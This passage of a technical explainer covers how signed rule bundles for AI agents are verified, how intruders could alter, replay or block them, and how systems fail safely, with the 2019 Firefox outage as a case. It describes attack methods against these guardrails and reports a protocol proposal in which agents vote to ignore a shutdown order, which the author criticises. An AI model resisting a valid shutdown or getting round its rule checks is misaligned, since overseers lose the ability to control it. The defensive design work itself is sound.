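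Advanced users can replace the verifier with their own plug-in, and the bundle specifies which plug-in should check it. An operator who registers both a strict plug-in and a lax one therefore lets the sender choose which one checks the bundle. Verification is safer if nothing in an unverified bundle can influence how the verifier checks it.

The signed list may include a "scope" label, which must match the operator's setting exactly. OPA ignores the issuer's name and the signing time. Its three verification steps also don't compare revision numbers, so they can't distinguish last year's bundle from this week's. OPA is established software, but its documentation gives no figures for how many operators turn on signature checks.

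### Five checks in agentkernel and two in mur_core

agentkernel does look at dates and versions. Its function for verifying a bundle runs five checks and stops at the first failure:

1. The key ID in the bundle matches one of the configured trust anchors.
2. Today's date falls within that trust anchor's period of validity.
3. The Ed25519 signature is valid for the version, expiry date and rules.
4. The bundle has not expired.
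5. The version is not below the minimum, if the calling program supplies one.

The verifier checks the signature before it relies on the expiry date or the version, so it doesn't act on values an intruder could have changed. The exception is the key ID, which is unsigned and which the verifier must read first to find the right key. This is harmless in ordinary use, since a false ID leads the verifier to a different key and the signature check fails.

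The last two checks are optional. A bundle without an expiry date never expires, and a calling program that supplies no minimum version will accept any version. The function never parses the rules, so a bundle can pass all five checks and still contain a syntax error.

The simpler verifier in mur_core recomputes the SHA-256 hash of the signed text, compares it with the checksum in the file, and then checks the signature on the hash. The comparison adds no security, since anyone can compute a checksum, but it gives the operator a more precise error message. One of the library's tests narrows a ban on deleting the whole disk to a ban on deleting the home folders, and the verifier reports a checksum mismatch.

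The program that calls the signature check in mur_core supplies the public key, so whether the check protects anything depends on that program. If it takes the key from the same file as the rules, an intruder can supply their own key along with their own rules.

Both libraries use ed25519-dalek's `verify` instead of `verify_strict`, so they don't reject weak public keys during verification. Both are useful examples of working code with tests, but nothing in either shows how many people run it. agentkernel includes its signing code only if the developer enables the "enterprise" feature.

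### Microsoft's proposed 17 steps

Microsoft proposes a much longer sequence. If any step fails, the bundle doesn't load, and no setting turns a failure into a warning. The steps fall into seven groups:

| Steps | What the verifier does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Fetches the archive, inspects its contents and hashes the manifest | Archives that overwrite other files or exhaust the machine |
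| 4–7 | Finds the publisher in `trust.yaml`, consults the operator's block list, obtains the publisher's keys and checks the signature | Bundles from unknown, blocked or impersonated publishers |
| 8 | Compares each file with its hash in the manifest | Altered rule files |
| 9–10 | Parses the rules and compares their subject matter, version and age with the operator's limits | Publishers that exceed their remit, and outdated rules |
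| 11–12 | Looks for the bundle in a public append-only log and, if required, checks a record of how it was built | Bundles issued in secret, or built in an unapproved way |
| 13–14 | Compares the bundle with the hash recorded at installation and repeats the process for every bundle it depends on | Later substitutions and unchecked dependencies |
| 15–17 | Merges the rules with those already loaded, writes an audit record and passes the rules to the policy engine | Bundles that cancel another bundle's prohibitions, and loads that leave no trace |

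OPA's three steps correspond roughly to steps 2, 7 and 8. Most of the other steps cover cases where the signature is genuine but the bundle still shouldn't be loaded, for example because it is old or because its publisher isn't authorized to change that kind of rule.

Dependencies need their own checks because a signature on one bundle doesn't cover the contents of another. Under Microsoft's format, a manifest that builds on another bundle must include that bundle's publisher, name and exact content hash, not a version range such as "version 2 or later". The publisher's signature therefore also fixes exactly which other rules come with the bundle.

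The merging step resolves conflicts between bundles that load together. For example, one bundle may forbid payments to sanctioned companies while another allows all payments to regular suppliers. The verifier would collect the prohibitions from all bundles before considering any permissions, and a prohibition would always override a permission. If a bundle contained a rule to withdraw another bundle's prohibition, the entire set would fail.

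The audit record would include the content hash, the fingerprint of the signing key and the kinds of rules the bundle contains, so an inspector could see which bundle an agent had loaded.

Microsoft also wants developers to run the same steps when they build an application, so that a bad bundle fails before it reaches a live server. Operators would repeat them on a schedule in production. If somebody edits a rule file on the server after the startup check, the next scheduled check would find that the file no longer matches. The result also depends on the publisher's keys, which step 6 obtains from the publisher's website or from a cached copy, although Microsoft describes it as depending only on the bundle, `trust.yaml` and the file of recorded hashes.

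As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, an index of the toolkit's design decisions, still listed the design as "proposed", which Microsoft defines as under review. According to the design record, all its cryptographic components are already "accepted", which means implemented. But the index also listed two of the records the design builds on as proposed: the one that supplies publisher identities and the one that supplies the canonical form and the log.

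Two other descriptions of the toolkit don't mention a finished bundle verifier. Microsoft's *Agent Governance*, the download page for version 4.0.0, calls the release a public preview and mentions signing only for plug-ins. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a review of the software available in September 2026, covers features up to version 4.1.0 without mentioning signed rule bundles and found no production deployments to cite. Neither is a complete inventory, so unfinished or undocumented code may exist.

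### Why the verifier checks bytes before it reads rules

A verifier should check the signature before parsing the rules, because parsers are complicated software and a malicious file can exploit their bugs or features. Some YAML parsers, for example, create program objects specified in the file, which can allow the file to run code on the machine. Checking the signature first ensures that only files from publishers the operator has accepted reach the parser, so an intruder can't attack it with a file that lacks a valid signature.

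Microsoft's order follows this principle for the rule files but not for the manifest. The verifier picks a key based on the publisher named in the manifest, so it has to parse the manifest's JSON before verifying it. This is less risky than parsing unverified YAML, since JSON is a much simpler format. OPA checks the signature on its list of hashes first, but it has to parse each JSON or YAML data file to compute the file's hash, so it parses an altered file before it can detect the alteration.

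Rules signed with an accepted publisher's key can also cause trouble, because the publisher made a mistake or someone stole the key. A badly written text pattern in a content filter can occupy a simple pattern matcher for hours. Microsoft would therefore limit each pattern to 1,024 characters, use a matching method without this weakness, and stop any match that takes too long. It would also limit the number of rules and reject YAML files with repeated fields.

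Unpacking the archive comes even earlier and is riskier than it looks. Microsoft's bundles are tar archives, which combine many named files into one. A careless program creates each file wherever its name points. Suppose `trust.yaml`, the list of accepted keys, is one folder above the place where the verifier unpacks bundles, and an intruder sends an archive with an entry called `../trust.yaml`. The two dots mean "one folder up", so unpacking the archive replaces the list with the intruder's version, and the verifier then checks the intruder's signature against it.

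Links are dangerous for a similar reason. An entry can be a link to another folder on the disk, and a later entry can then write a file through it. Duplicate names are also a problem, because the verifier might hash one entry and the policy engine might load the other. Microsoft's verifier would refuse all of these before writing anything to disk.

It would also refuse archives above 10 MiB, single files above 2 MiB and bundles with more than 256 files, unless the operator changes these limits. Without size limits, an attacker who can't forge a signature could still fill the machine's memory and stop the agent. Microsoft recommends keeping the checked files in memory and never unpacking them to disk. The policy engine then receives the same bytes the verifier hashed, and nobody can swap a file in between.

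The verifier must also refuse unlisted files. Adding a rule file doesn't change the manifest or any listed file, so the signature and listed hashes remain valid. A policy engine that loads everything in the `policies` folder would then load an attacker's rule too. A missing file is just as serious, since it may be the one that contains the prohibitions.

Taken literally, Microsoft's rule against unlisted files would make a verifier reject every bundle. The manifest is a file in the archive, but it can't list its own hash, because writing the hash into the file would change the hash. Implementers will have to exempt the manifest from the rule. They will also have to exempt any proof that the bundle is in the public log, because nobody can produce that proof until the manifest is final.

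### One bundle in four variants

Suppose the finance office issues this bundle, signs the manifest and enters it in the log. The company's `trust.yaml` contains the fingerprint of the office's key, and the version is current.

```
manifest.json              publisher, version 1.4.0, file hashes
policies/payments.yaml     a person approves payments above 1000
policies/sanctions.yaml    no payments to sanctioned companies
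LICENSE                    terms of use
```

The intact bundle passes every step of Microsoft's pipeline, and the policy engine receives the rules.

In another copy, an intruder has changed the limit from 1000 to 9000. The verifier hashes each file as it reads the archive, so it detects in step 2 that `payments.yaml` doesn't match the manifest. If the intruder also updates the manifest to match, the signature check in step 7 fails.

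Another intruder leaves the existing files alone and adds `policies/override.yaml`, which allows payments of up to 100,000 dollars. The signature is still valid and every listed file is intact, so the verifier rejects the bundle in step 2 only because it compares the file names in the archive with those in the manifest. If the intruder also adds the new file to the manifest, the signature breaks as before.

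The last intruder builds a complete bundle and signs it with his own key. If he names himself as the publisher, step 4 fails because `trust.yaml` has no entry for him. If he claims to be the finance office, step 7 fails because his key's fingerprint doesn't match the one listed for that office.

The other verifiers would stop the altered versions at these points, assuming that the operator has configured the right key:

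| Variant | OPA | agentkernel | mur_core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | loads | loads | valid |
| One digit changed | file hash | signature | checksum |
| Unlisted file added | list of files | not applicable | not applicable |
| Unknown key | signature | key ID, or signature if the intruder copies the ID | signature |

agentkernel and mur_core sign one text and not a collection of files, so an intruder would have to insert the additional rule into that text, where the checksum or the signature would reveal it. An OPA server with no check configured would load all three altered bundles once the intruder had deleted the signature file.

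## What should an AI system do when its rules cannot be verified?

The verifier on the payments machine has rejected an altered bundle, and invoices still need processing. The agent could stop, continue under its previous rules, do only part of its work, or ignore the failure and carry on. The right choice depends on why the check failed, whether the machine still has rules that passed an earlier check, and who would be harmed if the agent stopped.

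### What a failed check can mean

Every kind of failure has both innocent and hostile explanations:

| What the verifier finds | Innocent cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| No signature | The release script skipped the signing step | An intruder replaced the rules and deleted the signature |
| Wrong signature | The download was damaged, or a tool changed the line endings | An intruder edited the rules |
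| Unknown issuer | The issuer changed keys and nobody updated `trust.yaml` | An intruder signed with his own key |
| Expired rules | The issuer forgot to renew them, or the machine's clock is wrong | Somebody is blocking newer rules |
| Revocation status unreachable | The network or a server is down | A key thief is blocking news of the theft |

Operators should treat a missing signature, a wrong signature or an unknown issuer as tampering until somebody has investigated, because a bundle of rules planted by an intruder would show the same faults. Expired rules and an unreachable revocation service more often result from an oversight or an outage.

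A verification failure on one server rarely reveals its cause, but comparing servers helps. If every server rejects the same bytes, the issuer probably made a mistake. If one server rejects a bundle that the others accepted, and the hash of its copy differs, that copy changed in transit or on disk.

The right response also depends on which copy failed verification. A damaged update is no reason to doubt the rules already in memory. But if a scheduled check finds that the installed files have changed, someone with write access to the machine probably changed them and may also have changed `trust.yaml` or the verifier.

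### Four ways to respond

Microsoft's proposed bundle design is the strictest, refusing to load a bundle that fails any check. Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), an accepted decision about errors in the policy engine, gives the reasoning. If the engine allowed actions when an error occurred, an attacker could switch off the rules by causing errors, for example with malformed input. The engine therefore denies the action, and no setting changes this. Microsoft admits that a misconfigured rule will block legitimate actions until somebody fixes it, but expects people to notice blocked actions quickly, whereas wrongly allowed ones may go unnoticed.

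A system can refuse a new bundle of rules without stopping the agent. OPA, for example, keeps its existing bundle when it refuses a new one. The Microsoft design record doesn't specify whether a running agent keeps the rules it has already loaded.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also keeps old rules by default. Companies can centrally restrict what it does on their employees' computers, for example by banning certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, the program fetches these restrictions at startup and then hourly. If the startup fetch fails, it applies the last restrictions it successfully fetched and warns the user. If only some entries are invalid, it drops those and applies the rest. Microsoft forbids partial loading, which is safer when the invalid entry might be an important prohibition. Claude Code's behaviour concerns failed downloads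 and badly formed settings, not signatures, but its developers faced the same choice.

An agent can also drop to a restricted mode, in which it does only work that is safe under almost any rules. Aylward (2026), in *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, proposes this for high-risk agents that lose contact with the Authority, the body that would approve their actions. In restricted mode they could perform only pre-approved safe operations and communicate with the Authority. The time an agent may run offline depends on its risk tier:

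| Tier | Aylward's examples | Offline operation |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Chatbots, filters | Unlimited |
| T1 | Coding assistants | Unlimited |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | One hour, using saved approvals |
| T3 | Critical infrastructure | Five minutes, then restricted mode |
| T4 | Weaponized systems | Forbidden |

Unlimited offline time seems permissive for a coding assistant that can delete files. The protocol also doesn't specify what a T2 agent does after its one-hour limit, which matters if the agent is driving a car. Elsewhere, Aylward lists an unreachable Authority as a trigger for automatic shutdown and requires a token from the Authority to restart. An agent that shut down because of an outage would therefore have to stay off until the outage ended. AIGA is one author's proposal, submitted as an Internet-Draft (a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force) that expired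 on 30 July 2026.

The last option is to log a warning and continue without verified rules. This makes sense during a trial, when the operator wants to know how often the check would fail. PGXN's *ADR-003* (2026), a design record from a small open-source project, takes a similar approach to enforcing rules. New installations only log what the rules would have blocked, and the project recommends enforcement after a trial period. On a live payments system, continuing after a warning is dangerous because an intruder could tamper with the rules and the system would keep running.

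### Blocked updates and corrupted updates

Suppose the finance office discovers a fraud and lowers the payment limit from $5,000 to $1,000. The fraudster can't forge the office's signature, but he can damage every copy of the new bundle on its way to the agents. If the agents fall back on their old rules when the signature check fails, they will go on making payments of up to $5,000 for as long as he keeps damaging the copies.

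If a company's payments agents stop whenever they cannot verify their rules, anyone who can change one byte of a download can halt all of them, without having a key or knowing what the rules are. Letting the agents continue under their old rules avoids this, but it allows an attacker who can block updates to keep those old rules in force.

Corrupting a rule update achieves no more than blocking it, because the verifier treats a damaged bundle as if nothing had arrived. Either way, the agent keeps following its old rules, but only for a fixed time after it last received proof that they were current. This deadline limits how long an attacker can keep the agent on outdated rules. The issuer therefore has to send that proof regularly, even when the rules haven't changed.

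A longer deadline allows a larger loss. An agent that makes 20 payments an hour, each up to 5,000 dollars, can pay out 100,000 dollars in an hour and 2.4 million in a day. But if the deadline is much shorter than an ordinary network outage, routine faults will keep stopping the agent. Restricted mode eases this conflict by letting the agent continue under a spending limit. If it may pay out only 10,000 dollars in total until it receives fresh rules, the loss cannot exceed that amount, however long the outage lasts.

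Microsoft's design accepts bundles up to 365 days old by default. That is convenient for a stable set of prohibitions, but if the age limit were the only safeguard, somebody who blocked the new payment limit could benefit from the old one for months. An operator with urgent rules would have to shorten the period or raise the minimum version number on each machine.

### Firefox's add-ons in May 2019

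Failing closed can also do damage when there is no attacker. The Firefox browser loads an add-on (a small program such as an ad blocker) only if Mozilla has signed it. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes the chain of certificates behind those signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named holder for a certain period. Mozilla kept its root key offline and used it every few years to sign an intermediate certificate. It then used the intermediate certificate's key to sign a separate certificate for each add-on.

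Nearly all of the more than 15,000 Firefox add-ons depended on one intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox could no longer verify the add-ons, so it disabled them even though nobody had altered them. Each browser repeated the check about once a day at its own time, so the failure spread gradually. According to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons.

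Mozilla first sent an update that suspended the daily check. This protected users whose add-ons still worked. Re-signing every add-on would have taken too long, and users would have had to update some by hand. The engineers instead issued a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one but a later expiry date, so the existing signatures verified again.

An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key. The team then produced several unsuitable certificates, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began sending out the fix less than nine hours after learning of the problem, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours later. Some users lost data stored by their add-ons.

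Mozilla's fastest way to deliver the repair was a system built for experiments, which reached only users who shared usage data with the company. Some people turned on data sharing just to get their add-ons back. Mozilla promised in *What we do when things go wrong* (2019) to delete a week of this data for all users. *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) lists eight versions of the repair add-on and six browser releases over the following weeks, some of which fixed faults in earlier repairs. The last fix went out on 24 May.

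*Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla had generated a replacement certificate before the old one expired. But the teams that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored expiry dates. After an earlier outage, Firefox had stopped checking the dates on individual add-ons' certificates, but it still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. The testers didn't know that they needed to test what happened when the intermediate certificate expired.

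Mozilla concluded that it needed a list of everything in Firefox with an expiry date, and a fast update channel that works when everything else is down and doesn't depend on data sharing. It also wanted testers available during emergencies, because it had released hurried repairs with too little testing. Saint-Andre and Miller recommended setting the clocks on some test machines to future dates, which any operator of signed rules can easily do.

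One of Mozilla's root certificates expired on 14 March 2025. This time the company had put a new root certificate into newer versions of the browser and told users to update. Mozilla's *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned that add-ons would stop working in versions older than 128, apart from a long-term support release. Five days after the expiry, Mozilla reported a bug that affected some older add-ons even in updated browsers. Planning prevented a repeat of 2019, but it didn't help people who couldn't update.

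Saint-Andre and Miller also asked whether it would be enough for a certificate to have been valid when the add-on was signed. This would be useful for rule sets because an issuer could retire a signing key on schedule without disabling every rule set signed with it. Each rule set would keep its own expiry date. The verifier would need trustworthy evidence of when the issuer signed, since a thief with the retired key could otherwise backdate a signature.

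### First starts and empty rule sets

Refusing to load a component that cannot be verified is safe if the component only gives the system new abilities. But a rule set mostly restricts what the system can do, so a system that runs without it has fewer restrictions, just as ads return when Firefox disables an ad blocker.

Rejecting rules that cannot be verified can remove protections if the system allows actions by default. Microsoft's draft specification, *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), requires the engine to allow an action if no rules are loaded. One example rules file in the specification blocks code execution and allows everything else. If the verifier rejects that file and the program starts anyway, the agent is allowed to execute code, so the system as a whole fails open even though the verifier failed closed.

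The same specification requires the engine to deny actions after an unhandled error, including an error while loading rules. This doesn't protect the agent if the startup program catches the verifier's error and passes an empty list of rules to the engine, because the error never reaches the engine. There is a similar gap when external engines such as OPA return error messages. The main engine skips any external engine that returns one, and if they all do, it uses the default action, which is "allow" unless the rules specify otherwise. This seems to conflict with the requirement to deny when communication with an external engine fails.

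Even a validly signed file allows everything by default if it contains no rules. In another part of the toolkit, an empty list of allowed tools means every tool is allowed, and the software ignores fields it doesn't recognize. An issuer who misspells `allowed_tools` could therefore sign a strict list and get no restriction on tools.

Operators should set the default action to "deny" and have the startup program confirm that it loaded the specific bundle it expected. ShadowAudit, a small open-source project, blocks an agent's tool calls if the rule file is missing or malformed, according to its documentation, *fail closed enforcement*.

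An agent that denies by default can do nothing useful if it can't get rules on its first start. It has no earlier verified rules to keep using, so it has to stop or enter a restricted mode. Stopping usually does little harm, because nobody depends on the new agent yet. When an update fails, by contrast, the agent already has work in progress and a set of verified rules.

By default, Claude Code takes more risk on a first launch, when it has no saved restrictions. If the fetch fails, it continues without them and warns the user, though restrictions the company has installed on the computer by other means still apply. A company can configure it to exit instead. Even when the fetch succeeds, a session may open a few seconds before the restrictions arrive. A company may accept that delay on a developer's laptop, but a payments agent could send money in that time.

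If a server keeps its rules only in memory and crashes during an outage, it restarts with no rules, like a new server. OPA can save its active bundle to disk and load it at startup when it can't reach the bundle server, but the operator has to turn this on. Companies that start new servers every hour should build a recent signed bundle into the server image, so that each machine starts with rules it can verify. The verifier should check the saved copy again at every start, because an intruder may have changed it.

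### A chatbot, a payments agent and a hospital system

The examples below are a chatbot that answers customers' questions, the payments agent, and a hospital system that monitors patients' readings, alerts nurses and suggests dose changes. The times given are illustrative, and an operator should adjust them based on its own record of outages.

| Situation | Chatbot | Payments agent | Hospital system |
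|---|---|---|---|
| First start without verified rules | Restricted mode | Refuse to start | Refuse to start |
| Update missing or rejected | Keep old rules for a week | Keep old rules for an hour, then restricted mode | Keep old rules until staff take over |
| Installed rules altered | Stop and reinstall | Stop at once | Restricted mode while staff take over |

On a first start, the chatbot can give out opening hours and a phone number from fixed text, with the AI model and all its tools switched off. This is more useful than an error page and carries almost no risk. The payments agent should not start, because invoices can wait a day and the company may never recover a wrong payment. The hospital should also wait, since its nurses still have the procedures they used before. But if the hospital's system restarts during a shift, it should load its last verified rules from disk.

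When an update fails, the chatbot can keep its old rules for a week, because most rule changes are minor and it can't spend money. The operator still needs a separate way to switch it off if an urgent correction doesn't get through. The payments agent gets an hour, which covers many short outages. After that it can prepare payments but not send them, so a person can release the urgent ones.

The hospital system shouldn't stop automatically at a deadline, because at three in the morning that could leave patients unwatched. An alarm should sound at once, and a named person should decide when enough staff are present to take over. Under AIGA, the system would have only five minutes if it counted as critical infrastructure. That would be acceptable only if the pre-approved safe operations included alerts to nurses. AIGA's tiers mostly reflect the harm an agent can do by acting, but an operator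 also has to consider the harm of stopping it.

If somebody has altered the installed rules, the chatbot may publish an intruder's text under the company's name, as Grok did after an unauthorized change to its prompt. Taking the chatbot offline for a few hours while the operator reinstalls it would do less harm. The payments agent has to stop too. Restricted mode wouldn't protect the company, because the intruder may also control the policy engine that enforces it. The operator should block the agent's access at the bank, which the intruder can't undo from the agent's machine.

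A hospital AI system that cannot verify its rules should stop suggesting doses, because altered rules could let a dangerous dose through. It should keep sending alerts while nurses start checking patients themselves, but nurses should not take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well. Alerts are safest on a separate device with simple fixed limits, because it keeps working when the AI system's rules fail.

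### Alarms and emergency overrides

Keeping old rules is dangerous if nobody knows the system is still using them. OPA reports a rejected bundle in its error log and through a status service that other programs can query. In Microsoft's bundle design, the verifier writes its audit record in step 16, so a bundle that fails the signature check in step 7 produces no audit record. The engine specification partly fills this gap by requiring an error log entry for failures while loading rules.

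A useful report includes the reason for the failure, the hash of the rejected bundle, the rules now in force and the time the agent will stop. Claude Code has a command that shows whether the latest fetch succeeded, the reason for any failure, and whether a saved policy still applies.

Someone who can block updates may also be able to block error reports. A central monitor should therefore expect regular reports from every machine and raise an alarm when one stops reporting or reports an old manifest hash. Altered files on a live server justify waking someone at night, but ten minutes without revocation data usually doesn't, because a team woken for every short outage will soon ignore the alarms.

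Emergency changes need different safeguards depending on whether they tighten or loosen the rules. Microsoft's design lets an operator block a bundle or a key by adding one line to `trust.yaml`, without waiting for the publisher. One engineer on duty should be able to do this, because a block can't give an agent new powers. But a block can still halt the whole fleet, and AIGA requires signatures from several regions before an Authority can shut down a fleet.

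Loosening the rules safely is harder. A switch that loads unverified bundles would give intruders an obvious target. But an operator with no approved emergency procedure may add an unknown key to `trust.yaml` and forget to remove it.

A better approach is to prepare an emergency bundle in advance, with narrow rules and a key that the operator has already listed as a trust anchor. Two people who don't benefit from the agent's payments should have to sign the bundle before it takes effect, and it should expire within a day. The ordinary verifier can then check it like any other bundle. Mozilla's lasting repair worked similarly. Firefox accepted the new certificate through its normal checks, and Mozilla later removed the update that had suspended those checks.

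On a hospital ward, waiting for a second signature could harm a patient, so one senior clinician should be able to override the system alone, with a review the next day. Aylward instead proposes that high-risk agents vote on a suspicious order from the Authority, such as an order to shut down a hospital. If more than 75 percent reject the order, the agents ignore it, enter restricted mode and alert human reviewers. This could stop a malicious order, but it also lets AI systems refuse a validly signed shutdown, and agents with the same fault could all vote the same way. A clinician on the ward can judge the danger to patients without giving the agents that power.

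The software should record every override before it takes effect, in a log that the person using the override can't edit. The entry should name the person, the reason, the machines and rules affected, and the time when the override ends.

An AI system that shuts down because it can't verify its rules must still allow repairs. Mozilla's engineers had turned off their own signing system and then needed workarounds to sign the repair. Claude Code avoids a similar problem by keeping its login commands available even when it refuses to start without fresh restrictions, so a user with an expired login can sign in and fetch them. It also doesn't apply saved network settings, such as a proxy address, until the server has confirmed them, so a faulty address in the old settings can't block the download that would correct it.

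## How are replayed old rules and stolen signing keys dealt with?

An attacker who can't forge the finance office's signature can still send the agents an old bundle that the office signed. Version numbers and expiry dates limit this replay. An attacker who steals the office's private key can sign any rules, with any version number and date. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the issuer has to split the power to sign among several keys and be able to revoke any that are stolen.

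### Version 7 after version 8

Suppose the office issues version 7 of its payment rules on 1 March, with a limit of 10,000 dollars. It then discovers a fraud and issues version 8 on 1 April, with a limit of 1,000 dollars. The fraudster has kept a copy of version 7 and controls the server that the agents download their rules from. In mid-April he serves version 7 again.

If a verifier checks only signatures, it accepts version 7, and the agent goes back to paying invoices of up to 10,000 dollars. To prevent this, the verifier can record that it has loaded version 8 and reject any version with a lower number. It has to store the latest version number on disk, where a restart won't erase it and an intruder can't change it. To restore the old limit, the office has to issue the old text as version 9.

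A newly installed verifier has no earlier version number to compare against, so it loads version 7. The operator can build a minimum version of 8 into the server image, but then somebody has to update the image after every release.

Remembering the last version also doesn't help a machine that never received version 8, because the fraudster can keep sending it version 7. Security engineers call this a freeze attack.

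### A seven-day expiry date

The office can limit both attacks by re-signing the rules every week, each time with an expiry date seven days ahead in the signed text. Suppose it re-signs version 7 on 8, 15, 22 and 29 March, then releases version 8 on 1 April. The last copy of version 7 expires on 5 April, so the fraudster can use it for only four days after version 8 comes out. If the office had re-signed version 7 just before replacing it, he would have had almost seven days. Once the last copy expires, every verifier refuses version 7, including new verifiers and those that never saw version 8.

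The seven-day limit means the office has to sign the rules at least once a week. If it misses a week, its agents stop or fall back to whatever the operator has chosen for expired rules. Signing daily would leave six days to repair a broken signing server, but few people will fetch a key from a safe every morning. The office will be tempted to leave the key on a networked server, where a thief can reach it.

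Expiry also relies on the verifier's clock. An intruder who can set the clock back to March can use version 7 again.

### The four roles in The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates. It uses a separate key with limited authority for frequent signatures, so the more important keys can stay offline. TUF doesn't restrict file types, so it could be used to distribute rule sets as well as programs.

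TUF divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many must sign | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each rule file | Altered or invented rules |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of all targets lists | Mixtures of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | The version and usually the hash of the latest snapshot, with a short expiry | Freezes |

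An agent's update program would check for new payment rules like this:

1. It fetches any newer root files and learns which keys are valid for each role.
2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks its signature, version number and expiry date.
3. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp file describes and refuses it if any version number in it has gone down.
4. It fetches the targets list that the snapshot describes and checks its signature and expiry date.
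5. It fetches the rule file and compares its size and hash with the targets list.

The fraudster now also needs an old timestamp file to replay version 7. A machine that has seen a newer timestamp file rejects the old one because its version number is lower. A new machine accepts the old file only until it expires, which could be a day after the office signed it. If he serves nothing, the agent detects that it can't get a fresh timestamp, but TUF leaves the response up to the application.

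The snapshot role protects rules that depend on each other. Suppose one team lists payment rules and another lists sanctions rules, and the office moves its ban on payments to shell companies from the first list to the second. An attacker who combines the new payments list with the old sanctions list gets a rule set without the ban, although both lists have genuine signatures. TUF calls this a mix-and-match attack, and the snapshot prevents it by recording which versions belong together.

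### What a thief can do with each key

Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, analysed what happens when an attacker who can also answer the agents' requests steals the keys for one or more roles. Applied to rule sets, their results look like this:

| Keys stolen | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new rules until another role's file expires |
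| Timestamp and snapshot | Also combine lists from different releases |
| Targets | Nothing yet |
| Targets, snapshot and timestamp | Issue his own rules |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys and issue his own rules |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to stay online, but it can't change a rule on its own. Samuel and colleagues recommend using a single key for the timestamp role and requiring at least two signatures for the root and targets roles. They suggest that timestamps expire after a day or two if download servers synchronize daily, while root files can last for years.

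These results come from reasoning about the design, not from attacks on live systems. The team built two prototypes, one for the public library of Python packages. With more than 8,000 packages, the snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. A company with a few rule files would hardly notice the overhead.

Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from an open-source project for signing software, calls frequent re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF and the threat it addresses "pretty narrow". That criticism is fair if most rule changes are minor. But a limit lowered after a fraud is like a security patch, and the fraudster has an obvious reason to keep the system from receiving it.

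If verifiers remember version numbers, someone with a stolen signing key can sign a file with an enormous version number, and verifiers will then reject every genuine update as too old. This is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. TUF clients recover by deleting their saved timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

Programmers can also get the checks wrong. The Go version of TUF compared new version numbers with zero instead of the last trusted number, so the check always passed, according to Arawa's *CVE-2022-29173*, a copy of the public vulnerability record. Version 0.3.0 fixed this. A subtler mistake would be to ignore a saved timestamp once it has expired, because an attacker could then wait for it to expire and roll the machine back. VMware describes a test in TUF's reference implementation that guards against this.

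### How agentkernel and Microsoft compare with TUF

Neither published design for AI rules uses TUF's four roles. agentkernel relies on a single signature. Its verification function stores nothing between calls, so the calling program has to store the highest version seen and pass it in as the minimum.

In Microsoft's proposed design, the operator sets a minimum version for each publisher in `trust.yaml`. This minimum applies to every bundle the publisher issues, which creates a conflict in the design's own examples. The sample `trust.yaml` requires version 1.2.0 or later from a publisher called Contoso, but the sample lockfile contains a Contoso bundle for cost limits at version 0.4.1. A verifier that applied the rule literally would reject that bundle. Setting a minimum for each bundle would avoid this.

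The lockfile, `agt-policies.lock`, gives stronger protection. It records the hash of every bundle at installation, and the verifier rejects any bundle whose hash differs. Once the operator has installed version 8, a replayed version 7 fails this check, even on a new server, provided the server has the current lockfile. But the lockfile also keeps a machine on version 7 until somebody installs version 8. An intruder who can restore both an old bundle and its matching lockfile gets past the check, and then only the minimum version can stop the replay.

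| Attack | agentkernel | Microsoft's proposal | TUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 replayed to a machine that has version 8 | Refused if the calling program supplies 8 as the minimum | Refused by the lockfile | Refused |
| Version 7 replayed to a new machine | Accepted unless it has expired or the program supplies a minimum | Refused if the lockfile or the minimum version is current | Refused once the old timestamp expires |
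| Version 8 withheld | Unnoticed until version 7 expires, if it ever does | Unnoticed for up to 365 days after version 7's creation date | Noticed when the timestamp expires |
| Thief with one signing key issues version 9 | Accepted | Accepted if the operator installs it | Refused if targets needs two signatures |

Shortening Microsoft's 365-day age limit to a week, as in the example above, would be awkward. The manifest includes the creation date, so changing the date changes the bundle's hash. Microsoft doesn't allow the same version number to be used for different contents, so the office would need a new version number every week, and every operator would have to update the lockfile each time.

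### Transparency logs

Microsoft uses a transparency log to enforce the rule that one version can't have two different contents. The log is a public record that anyone can add to but nobody can rewrite unnoticed. It hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains, which the log's operator signs. Changing any old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who had saved an earlier final hash could detect the change.

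To prove that it has recorded a bundle, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the final hash. Microsoft's sample lockfile contains an entry numbered 18,923,441, and a proof in a log of that size needs about 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

Without the log, a thief with Contoso's key could sign a second version 1.2.0 with looser limits and send it only to chosen victims. The issuer could also show an inspector one version 1.2.0 and give its agents another. Under Microsoft's rule, the log or the installation program must refuse the second version 1.2.0.

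The thief can get around this by calling his bundle version 1.2.1. The log accepts it because the number is new and the signature is valid. But the entry is public, so Contoso can discover the theft if somebody there watches the log for bundles the company didn't issue. The log's operator could also show different records to different people, who would notice only if they compared the signed final hashes they received.

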